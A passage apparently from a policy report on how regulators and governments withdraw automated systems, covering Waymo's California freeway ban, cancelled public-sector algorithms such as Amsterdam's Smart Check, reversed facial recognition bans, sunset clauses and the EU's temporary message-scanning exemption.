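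Waymo resumed freeway rides on about 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*), after a pause of about ten weeks. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

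The DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and driverless testing on all California freeways from 11 November. It concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite the earlier restriction and fixes. The DMV acted five days after the second incident, but almost six months after the seven cars entered closed lanes in May.

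The order applied only in California, but Waymo withdrew commercial freeway rides in its other markets too. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported. A company that runs much the same software everywhere has good reason to do this, since a fault that one state finds dangerous is likely to exist in the others. One state's order can therefore change how a company operates far outside that state.

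Waymo continued to provide over half a million trips a week on ordinary streets across all its cities. Riders who would have travelled by freeway might face longer journeys, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo's freeway service was still suspended on 20 November, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) covered the pause, and there was no news of its return by early December. The DMV has set no date for the service to resume, and Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

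A short trial without incidents would be weak evidence that Waymo had fixed the problem. The next known incursion came about 100 days after the July return. If incursions happened at random once every 100 days on average, Waymo would have about a 74 per cent chance of getting through a 30-day trial without one, even if it had fixed nothing. The trial would have to last about 300 days to cut that chance to 5 per cent. Staged closures on a test track, or supervised drives through real ones, could test the software in hundreds of construction zones much sooner. These tests would also need to include badly placed cones and conflicting signs, because a test based on the last failure may miss other kinds of failure.

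### Why the outcomes differed

The DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars but only part of Waymo's service. The new power to impose targeted restrictions made the milder outcome possible, but several other differences between the cases could also explain it.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A pedestrian dragged about 20 feet | No injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident, according to Waymo |
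| Scale | 950 vehicles in the recall after the collision | 3,871 vehicles in the June recall |
| Candour | The DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information | The DMV has not publicly accused Waymo of this |
| Formal powers | Suspension or revocation | Suspension, revocation or targeted restriction |
| What stopped | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California freeways |
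| Substitutes | Waymo, human drivers, public transport | Waymo on other streets, human drivers, public transport |
| Cost to riders | Loss of the service | Longer trips |

The DMV might have suspended Cruise even under the 2026 rules. A Cruise car could have dragged someone on any street at any hour, so restricting the cars to certain roads or times would not have removed the danger. Waymo's known failures in construction zones all happened on freeways or their ramps, so a restriction on which roads its cars could use suited the problem. A ban limited to construction zones would have been narrower, but a car that fails to recognise a closure cannot reliably avoid it. Waymo can add planned closures to its maps, but crews also close lanes at short notice.

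A company's candour matters more for a targeted restriction than for a complete suspension, because the DMV has to trust the company's data on how the cars still running behave. With a suspension, officials need only check that the cars have stopped. Waymo's recall report gave the dates and causes of its 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, while Cruise had just given the DMV a reason to doubt its future reports.

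The DMV itself was less open about Waymo in 2026 than it had been about Cruise. It announced Cruise's suspension the day it took effect, but Waymo's freeway ban became public six days after taking effect, when a newspaper reported it, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Until then, construction crews, passengers and officials in other states did not know that California had found an imminent hazard.

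Waymo's service also has many defenders. By September 2025 it was carrying over a million passengers a month in California. When Waymo applied for its 2026 expansion, the CPUC received 29 supportive responses and two protests. Supporters included chambers of commerce, organisations for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. A complete suspension would hurt blind people more than most, because they cannot drive. The freeway ban left most of the service in place, so these groups had much less reason to oppose it.

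A robotaxi service is much easier to withdraw than the welfare agency's software because human drivers and public transport could take most of the passengers. The Cruise and Waymo cases therefore don't show what happens when people have no substitute. There may be fewer human drivers to fall back on in future. San Diego's taxi advisory committee warned the CPUC that driverless cars would put drivers out of work and threaten the local taxi trade, and staff answered that competition with taxis was outside their review. The DMV looks at how the cars drive and the CPUC at how passengers fare in them, so neither permit requires anyone to check that a city could still manage if the cars had to stop.

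Two cases under one regulator cannot separate the effects of harm, candour, scale and legal powers, because all four changed between 2023 and 2026. They also don't show what an agency with less expertise, or a state without a comparable permit, would have done. The DMV has never tried to suspend Waymo's whole service, so nobody knows whether the DMV could withstand the opposition. A regulator with a milder sanction available might use it when a full suspension is needed. This may have happened in August 2023, when the voluntary fleet cut left Cruise cars on the road, where they still were at the time of the October collision. But in August nobody outside the company had reason to know about the pullover fault.

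### The cost of removing a safer driver

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, taking them off the road causes injuries as well as preventing them. In June, The American Bazaar (2026) reported Waymo's figures, which were more than 170 million autonomous miles and 13 times fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, or about 92 per cent fewer. In November, Potter reported that Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

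As a rough calculation, suppose human drivers had 10 injury crashes per million trips of the kind Waymo provides. An 82 per cent cut would bring that down to 1.8. If regulators everywhere suspended the whole service and human drivers took over its 500,000 weekly trips, there would be about four more injury crashes a week. Now suppose that regulators banned only freeway rides, that these had made up a further 50,000 trips a week, and that every affected passenger switched to a human driver. There would then be about 0.4 extra crashes a week, or 21 a year. To be worthwhile on safety grounds, the ban would have to prevent at least that much harm in construction zones and around police operations. There would be fewer extra crashes if many passengers stayed with Waymo and took a slower route.

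The crash rate and the number of freeway trips in this example are invented. The 82 per cent is real, but it is an average over all Waymo's driverless miles, most of which were probably on ordinary streets because the company opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. A system can be much safer than people overall and still be worse at recognising a closed lane. In that case a freeway ban reduces safety by less than the average suggests, and it may save lives.

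Deaths are too rare to show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two deaths in 170 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have no deaths over that distance about 13 per cent of the time, by chance. The national average is also a poor comparison, since it includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads where robotaxis don't operate.

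Government crash counts are not enough to answer the question either. Since 2021, companies have reported 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, seven of them serious, and two deaths, according to the California State Assembly's paper. The paper does not compare these figures with the miles driven or with human drivers on the same roads. Many of the crashes may have been other people's fault. In California, 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, in which the driver behind is usually to blame. But a car that brakes sharply without need can cause such a collision, and NHTSA investigated Cruise for this kind of braking until the company issued a software recall.

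Crash rates also don't show when shared software makes many cars repeat the same mistake. A tired driver who misreads a road closure takes one car through the cones. Three Waymo cars drove through them near Burlingame, and seven did so in the Bay Area in May, because they ran the same software. Nobody was hurt near Burlingame, so the incident would hardly affect an injury rate, but a regulator can count the risk before cars hit a construction crew. Crash rates also leave out the December power cut, when stalled cars blocked streets without necessarily hitting anyone.

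The objection is therefore strongest against suspending an entire service with a good overall record, and weakest against a restriction aimed at a recurring fault. It is also weaker against Cruise's suspension than it would be against a suspension of Waymo, because Waymo's crash figures cannot show how safe Cruise's cars were. California's new reporting rules will give the DMV each company's crashes and total mileage, so the department can calculate a crash rate without relying on the company's own comparison. To judge a freeway ban, the department would also need to know how many of those miles were on freeways.

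## Case collections: why public bodies withdrew algorithms

Public bodies seldom need a permit to use an algorithm in their own work, so often no regulator can suspend its use as the DMV suspended Cruise. Somebody has to persuade the agency to stop, or take it to court. Two research teams have collected cases of such attempts, and records from Amsterdam show in detail how the city came to stop a welfare algorithm.

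### What led governments to cancel 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand that governments or their suppliers had paused or cancelled. The team, from the Data Justice Lab, gathered the cases in 2020 by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. It then studied 12 systems in detail, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

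Governments cancelled three of the 61 systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. In the other 18 cases they banned or suspended a technology in advance, often facial recognition, though some of the police forces affected may already have been trying it through outside suppliers. Excluding the advance bans, 31 of 43 systems (72 per cent) were cancelled after being put into use. The true share is probably lower, because an agency that drops a system during development has little reason to announce it.

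All four fraud-detection systems in the detailed studies had been in use. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts ran from 2016 to 2019, and Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud ran from 2013 to 2015. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). But officials decided not to go ahead with the system in three of the four child-welfare cases.

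Redden and colleagues also recorded why each of the 61 systems ended.

| Recorded reason | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
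| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |

These numbers total 147, or about 2.4 reasons per system. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 had faced an official review or a legal challenge, so at least four had both. A newspaper investigation can prompt a lawsuit, and the lawsuit can force an agency to hand over documents that lead to a review. Counting the reasons does not show which ones would have been enough on their own.

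The most common reason for withdrawal, doubt about whether the system worked, is also the hardest to interpret. Agencies hold the performance data, so they may well have found that their software performed poorly. But an agency accused of discrimination may also find it less embarrassing to say the software was ineffective.

The team's search of news reports probably inflates the apparent role of the press, since it is unlikely to find systems that departments drop quietly. No one can calculate a cancellation rate from the list, because few governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. If the countries in the study had 200 such systems, the 61 cancellations would be about 31 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent if they had 6,000.

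### Why some contested systems stay in use

*The Fall of an Algorithm* covers 40 systems that people campaigned against, of which 24 had been abandoned by the time of the study and 16 were still in use. It compares the two groups, which is not possible with a list of cancelled systems alone. The researchers picked well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, so 24 out of 40 is not the success rate of campaigns.

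The researchers divide these campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or not occur: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. In discovery, outsiders learn that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had spent more than a year testing software to predict crime locations before a public report revealed the trial. In diagnosis, critics collect evidence. Students at Carnegie Mellon University filed a records request and learned that Pittsburgh had not meaningfully consulted the communities where it used the software. The city later abandoned the software.

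In the dissemination stage, critics publicise what they have found, and in the dialogue stage the owner has to respond. Tessa was a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a vice-president of the charity accused the user of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment after an outcry. The charity later withdrew the chatbot.

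In the decision phase, the owner can repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it, but a court or legislature can take that choice away. In the death phase, the owner moves to another way of working, and people who were harmed seek redress.

Takaful, which allocates cash assistance in Jordan, had not reached that phase when the study ended in 2024. Officials refused to release the poverty indicators the algorithm uses, which made it hard for critics to identify what was wrong.

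By comparing systems that fell within days with others that lasted for years, the researchers identified seven factors.

| Factor | Makes withdrawal easier | Makes withdrawal harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the system | Members of the public use it themselves, as with Tessa | Officials use it on people who may not know about it |
| Purpose | The owner states it openly, so critics can dispute it | The owner leaves it unclear |
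| Dependencies | It stands alone, like a chatbot | Other processes rely on it, as with benefit decisions |
| Public notice | The owner announces it before launch | The owner tries it in secret, as in Pittsburgh |
| Access for testing | Outsiders can run their own tests | The owner withholds the details, as in Jordan |
| Visibility of criticism | The complaints reach the press or spread online | The owner settles complaints in private |
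| Law and oversight | Legislators are willing to ban that kind of system | Critics have to rely on older laws in court |

Some of these factors greatly affected how long a campaign took. Oregon's child welfare department had been piloting an algorithm that predicted maltreatment for four years when it decided to halt the pilot, two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Disabled people in Arkansas waited three years and had to win in court before the state gave up an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

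Missouri's experience shows the value of public notice. The state published its plan for a home care algorithm, and legal aid groups worked with nurses to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. The state dropped the plan before the algorithm could harm anyone.

Dependencies affect how long a campaign takes and also what happens after it succeeds. When courts ruled against benefit algorithms, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry, as the imaginary welfare agency would. Tessa was easy to switch off, but the charity had dismissed its hotline staff shortly before the complaints began, so withdrawing the chatbot could not by itself restore the hotline.

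The seven factors are better evidence of what can matter than of how much each one matters. Tessa and Takaful differ on at least four of them, so these two cases can't show which factor kept Takaful in use. The researchers also worked from public documents, and few owners explained their decisions publicly. Some may have abandoned a system to save money, as Chappidi and Singh's findings suggest.

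### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check while it was still a pilot. The system gave each welfare application a risk score, based on 15 pieces of information, and flagged the riskier ones for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the software would flag fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

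Before launch, Amsterdam chose to measure bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by that measure, since it wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of them and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the Dutch ones, so it was biased against the Dutch by this measure. A model cannot satisfy every such measure at once when groups of applicants differ in how often they make errors.

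It also applied the measure to its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers were biased in a different way, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The team then adjusted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more weight to Western ones. In a new test, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

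The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports, which designed its own tests and had the city run them, also found that the model sent more people for investigation and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. The city's more favourable summary on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

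The disagreement may be partly due to the lack of a clear comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

The pilot was also small for measuring bias. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about 16 per cent of the time.

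Engineers could have fixed some of the faults. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, so the model's scores were probably far too high. Raising the score at which the model flagged an application would have cut the number of investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

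Members of the project team wanted more time to refine the model, and the pilot's manager suggested 12 months. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended ending the pilot because the software risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council endorsed the decision the following April.

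The people the system would affect had reached the same conclusion much earlier. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, told the city to stop the experiment. The council had no power to enforce this, and the city carried on after dropping age and some other variables in response.

Stopping was easy once the alderman had decided. Caseworkers could resume the screening, no other system relied on the scores, and no company or group of residents stood to lose much. The city had spent roughly €535,000. The alderman was prepared to continue only if the city could be certain that the software did not discriminate. Like default expiry, this condition put the burden of proof on the software's supporters.

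The caseworkers did not have to pass the same test, and according to the city's analysis they would have failed it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to a process that also had biases. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on those biases several times. The case is good evidence that a pilot can lead to a prompt withdrawal, but it does not show that welfare applicants are better off as a result.

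### What remains after a withdrawal

Smart Check left little behind because it ran for only a few months. Systems that run for years can leave a much larger "algorithmic imprint", a term that *The Fall of an Algorithm* credits to Upol Ehsan and colleagues. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses a similar concept and sorts what remains into six types: lost trust, unresolved responsibility, lost skills, distorted data, leftover procedures and lasting disadvantage for the people affected.

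A system's past decisions are the most direct effect that remains after it is withdrawn. In most of the cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* where owners abandoned a working system, they did not review its decisions. As far as the researchers know, no employer re-read the CVs its software had rejected, and no agency reopened the child welfare investigations it had closed.

The grading of British A-levels, the exams that decide many university places, was an exception. After students protested against grades assigned by an algorithm, the exam boards withdrew them worldwide and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. The boards could do this because they had such an assessment for each student. The welfare agency could do the same only if it had kept its caseworkers' assessments, or at least enough information to reassess each claim.

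Compensation can take much longer than withdrawal. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, according to Frimpong, or nearly 35,000 parents, according to the Pulitzer Center. Many fell into debt, and youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that the government paid each wrongly accused family €30,000, which would total €780 million for 26,000 families. But according to Frimpong, government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received any payment, two years after the system ended.

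In Arkansas, three plaintiffs received $460,000 between them, and hundreds of others whose care the state had also cut received nothing. The algorithm's supplier did not have to contribute.

It is harder to show that an organisation's staff keep thinking in a withdrawn system's categories. Frimpong gives the example of Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and suggests that recruiters who had seen its scores for years might have kept screening applicants in the same way. Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference, because nobody has published an independent account of how Amazon hired people afterwards. The risk is easier to see in data. If a risk score stays in a claimant's file without a label, the next official or algorithm to use the file may treat the score as fact.

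Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations that withdraw a system. They would keep the record of its decisions, review what went wrong, give people a way to contest their cases and make someone responsible for the remaining problems. The checklist has not yet been shown to work in practice, and Frimpong expects organisations to adopt it only if regulators or purchasing rules require them to.

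A program can also stay in use elsewhere after one city withdraws it, because that city has no say over the supplier's other customers. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime prediction program, in 2020. The company later renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Records requests showed that it still had contracts with dozens of American cities, and in 2023 another police technology company bought some of its intellectual property.

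### Whether withdrawals last

A government can also bring back the same kind of system. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, ruling that it violated the right to private and family life (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories*). Three years later Amsterdam was testing Smart Check, a different system with many more safeguards, on welfare applicants. The ruling had not removed the demand for software that looks for suspicious claims.

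In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, used facial recognition to scan people on the street. It identified no one in the police database, and the department gave it up. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, argues that this failure helped to discredit live facial recognition in the United States for more than two decades, apart from a few small jurisdictions. Tampa's withdrawal did not need a ban to last, because the police had no use for a tool that did not work. The technology has improved since then, so police have more reason to want it back.

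New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the city council voted 4–2 to let police request its use in violent crime investigations (Police Magazine, 2022). Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that police had used the technology for years when the rules did not allow it, so the ban may have changed less than its supporters hoped even while it was in force.

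The 2022 rules still prohibited using facial recognition for surveillance, but for two years New Orleans police secretly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private network of about 5,000 cameras run by a former police officer. In 2025 the department said it had paused the arrangement. A council member introduced a proposal to legalise live use, then withdrew it. By December police could use the network again, but the live alerts were still suspended, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

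Emails that an activist obtained through records requests show officers sending photographs to Project NOLA for facial recognition searches in November 2025. They are strong evidence that the pause did not end all use. The department dismissed complaints, saying that such requests did not count as using the technology. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against live facial recognition, presumes that the practice continued into 2026, but the records stop in November. Project NOLA had no contract with the police, so the city had none to cancel, and officers could reach the network from their own phones.

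Virginia reversed its ban even sooner. From July 2021 the state barred local and campus police from using facial recognition without the legislature's explicit authorisation, though the ban did not cover the State Police. Eight months later, lawmakers voted to lift it. According to Insurance Journal (2022), several said they had always seen the ban as a temporary measure to give them time to evaluate the technology. On that view the ban served its purpose, although eight months is a short time for an evaluation.

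The law that replaced the ban bars police from using a match to obtain a warrant or track someone in real time, and makes it a crime for an operator to run an unauthorised search. The software must also score at least 98 per cent for "true positives" in federal tests, according to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. That score measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, but not how often it picks out an innocent person when the culprit is not there. Opponents of the bill cited the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software mistakenly matched him to a shoplifter.

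Lifting the ban did not lead every department to adopt the technology. In the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' report *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), 132 police departments said they probably would not consider it within two years, and 26 said they might. Some cited other priorities or the difficulty of meeting the state's reporting requirements. Conditions on use can therefore limit a technology after a ban ends, if departments take them more seriously than New Orleans police did.

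New Orleans and Virginia are known because they reversed their bans, so they cannot show how often bans are reversed. Redden and colleagues stopped gathering cases in 2020, too early to see what became of most of the bans on their list. The two reversals do show that if a legislature can end a deployment by an ordinary vote, it can restore it the same way. Virginia's lawmakers also made their reversal provisional by setting the 2022 law to expire on 1 July 2026.

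## Legislative records: what happens when sunset clauses fall due

Legislators who put an expiry date on a law, as Virginia's did in 2022, are relying on someone to review the evidence again before that date. Since the 1970s, American legislatures have sometimes done this, but they have also renewed laws with little debate, traded their votes for something unrelated, or run out of time. More recently, France, the European Union and the city of Austin have each had to decide what to do about an expiring permission for automated surveillance.

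### Half a century of American sunsets

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states had one within a few years. These laws set closing dates for government agencies, so that legislators would have to justify keeping the agencies open. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies.

Texas kept its law, which dates from 1977. Most Texas agencies close on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature votes to continue them. A commission made up mainly of legislators, with its own permanent staff, first reviews each agency and recommends keeping, changing or abolishing it. Since 1977 the legislature has merged about 50 agencies into others and abolished about 40 outright, which is fewer than two abolitions per regular session, held every two years. The reviews have more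 effect than this count suggests, because legislators usually change how an agency works when they renew it. However, the deadlines may not have caused the closures, since legislatures without sunset laws abolish agencies too.

The deadlines have also given Texas politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the regular session ended without a bill to continue several agencies, including the medical licensing board, although nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had used the bill as leverage for unrelated measures, including one on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, where legislators renewed the agencies without passing the toilet bill.

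Some of the best-known sunset clauses in US federal law concern surveillance. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two. The government used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. That provision lapsed for about a day in 2015 before Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

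In 2008, Congress passed a separate power, Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications through American companies. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. During the 2024 renewal, the House considered an amendment requiring officials to get a warrant before searching that material for Americans' messages. The amendment failed on a 212–212 tie. If the law had been permanent, its critics would have struggled to get such a vote.

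### For and against expiry dates

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, made the general case for sunsets in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). When legislators respond to a new risk, they know little about it and may overreact. A temporary law has option value because it lets them act at once and correct their mistakes at renewal, when they know more. The drawback is that supporters have to assemble a majority more than once.

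Sofia Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to new technology in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She distinguishes ordinary sunset clauses from experimental laws, which also have an end date but apply only to certain places or groups so that people can evaluate the results. An experimental law needs a stated purpose and a real evaluation to be more than a law with an end date.

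The restriction of bulk phone collection in 2015 is good evidence for Gersen's argument. Opponents already had new information, but because the law was due to expire, defenders of the programme needed votes to keep it, whereas under a permanent law they could have kept it by doing nothing.

The opposite view is that temporary laws become permanent, and that until they do, renewals become routine or a chance to raise money. Rebecca Kysar, another American law professor, has argued that expiring tax breaks give legislators repeated chances to collect contributions from the companies that benefit. Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The 14 PATRIOT Act provisions that became permanent also fit this view.

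Other laws ended on time. A US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years. Christopher Koper's evaluation for the Justice Department that year judged that the ban's effects on gun violence were likely to be small at best, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. The politics of gun control probably mattered more than the study, but Congress did not treat a weak result as a reason to extend the test, whereas French senators did when an evaluation was inconclusive in 2025.

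### France: too little evidence to keep it or drop it

France's law on the 2024 Paris Olympics let police, firefighters and transport operators test software that analyses camera footage and alerts staff to possible danger. The experiment was to end on 31 March 2025, less than two years after the law took effect. Some towns and transport operators had already been using such software, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), but its legality was unclear.

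The law banned facial recognition and other biometrics, required people to stay in control, and let operators use the software only in real time at large or risky events. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for a month at a time. The data protection authority, the CNIL, carried out six inspections during the Olympics and three afterwards, and broadly found that operators kept to the uses the law allowed.

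The software looked for eight kinds of event. An evaluation committee with an independent chair found that it did well on only three.

| What the software looked for | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| People entering closed areas, moving the wrong way or crowding too densely | Satisfactory overall |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, because there were very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects and weapons | Uneven, with weapons tested only in Cannes |
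| Fires and people lying on the ground | Very poor |

Operators used the software 47 times at about 30 events, with around 800 cameras, for roughly €0.9 million. The senators counted eight resulting interventions on the ground, seven by the national railway's security staff and one by the Paris police. The cost per intervention was therefore more than €110,000, but this is a harsh measure because an operator may rightly decide that an alert needs no response. The streets were also heavily policed during the Olympics, so there was less for the software to add.

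The experiment had other weaknesses. The Olympics provided 29 days of use, but other events rarely lasted more than two or three. The interior ministry ruled out both drones and software that improves with use. Three of the four users had to test one company's product and only Cannes tested another's, so nobody could separate differences between the products from differences between Cannes and Paris.

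Thirty events were unlikely to reveal rare dangers. If a dangerous crowd surge happens at one in 200 large events, the chance of at least one surge in 30 events is about 14 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take around 460 events. Two more years would not fix this, but staged tests with volunteers might.

The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real" and found that the experiment did not infringe civil liberties. It criticised the training of operators and the public notices, which it thought were not visible enough. The senators concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended extending the experiment. They wanted longer trials outside major events, a wider choice of software, and legal guarantees of the committee's independence.

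A poor test can fail to show the value of a good system, so it can be reasonable to run a better one. The senators also praised the experiment as a real one, not a preview of something the government had already decided to keep. But their reasoning weakens the expiry date. If good results justify making a system permanent and inconclusive results justify another trial, only clearly bad results can end it, and a short trial may never produce any. All the services that used the software wanted to keep it or at least extend the trial, so there was little internal pressure to stop.

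The results could have supported a narrower renewal. Legislators could have let the detection of fires and fallen people lapse, kept testing the three uses that worked, and said in advance what result would end those too.

Parliament chose to extend the whole experiment to March 2027 through a clause in a bill on public transport security. On 24 April 2025, more than three weeks after the experiment had expired, the Constitutional Council struck out the clause, ruling that it had too little connection with the bill as originally introduced. The ruling was procedural, so the government could still propose the same extension in a more suitable bill.

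The government found one in its legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which at first proposed an end date of December 2027. A 2026 proposal would let the experiment run until 2030, but it is unclear whether Parliament has enacted that date. In a February 2026 debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026), Élisa Martin, a deputy who opposes the technology, said that the experiment now ran to March 2027. The Council had struck out the clause containing that date, however, so her remark is weak evidence that a valid extension was in force.

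The debate was about a different bill, which would allow similar software in shops. Supporters pointed to a rise in theft. Martin replied that shops were already using the software illegally and that the bill would legalise the practice. Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green deputy, argued that in 2023 the Constitutional Council had reserved the technology for threats to public order and terrorism. Shops fell outside the original experiment, so its expiry date gave legislators no control over this use, and they could learn little about shoplifting from an evaluation based on stadium crowds.

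### The EU: permission lapsed but the scanning went on

In December 2020 the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover webmail and messaging apps, so companies no longer had a clear right to scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that allowed this scanning but did not require it. Most scanning compares images with a database of known abuse material, and some companies use AI to find new images or spot adults grooming children.

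The exemption was meant to last until a permanent law replaced it. It was first due to expire on 3 August 2024, but legislators extended it to 3 April 2026 because the permanent law was not ready, according to *Opinion 7/2026* (2026) from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor. The EDPS had objected in 2020 that the exemption had no clear legal basis for processing personal data and no effective safeguard against indiscriminate scanning. It repeated both objections in 2024 and 2026.

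National governments, acting through the Council of the EU, wanted more than another extension. In November 2025 they adopted a negotiating position on the permanent law that would delete the temporary law's expiry date without substantially strengthening its safeguards. This is very direct evidence that temporary measures tend to become permanent, although the governments had not secured the change by the time the exemption expired.

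#### An evaluation that could not settle the argument

The law required the European Commission to evaluate the exemption. Its report, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232*, came out on 27 November 2025, about four months before the expiry date. Many national governments had sent their data late, and some had sent only part of it or none. Companies had not used the standard reporting form, arguing that it arrived too late in the period. They also measured errors in different ways.

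| Company | Found in the EU in 2024 | Reported error rate | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.5 million items | 0.12% | Items restored and account actions reversed |
| Microsoft | More than 5,800 items | None given | Too little data to calculate a rate |
| Google | 1,824 items | 0.54% | Matches to known images that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Yubo | 4,484 cases | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |

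Meta's rate looks low partly because it probably leaves out people whose photos the software wrongly removed but who never appealed. Google's figure covers only matches to known images, the easiest kind of detection, while Yubo's covers only new images and grooming, which are harder to detect. The table therefore can't show that Yubo's software is worse than Google's.

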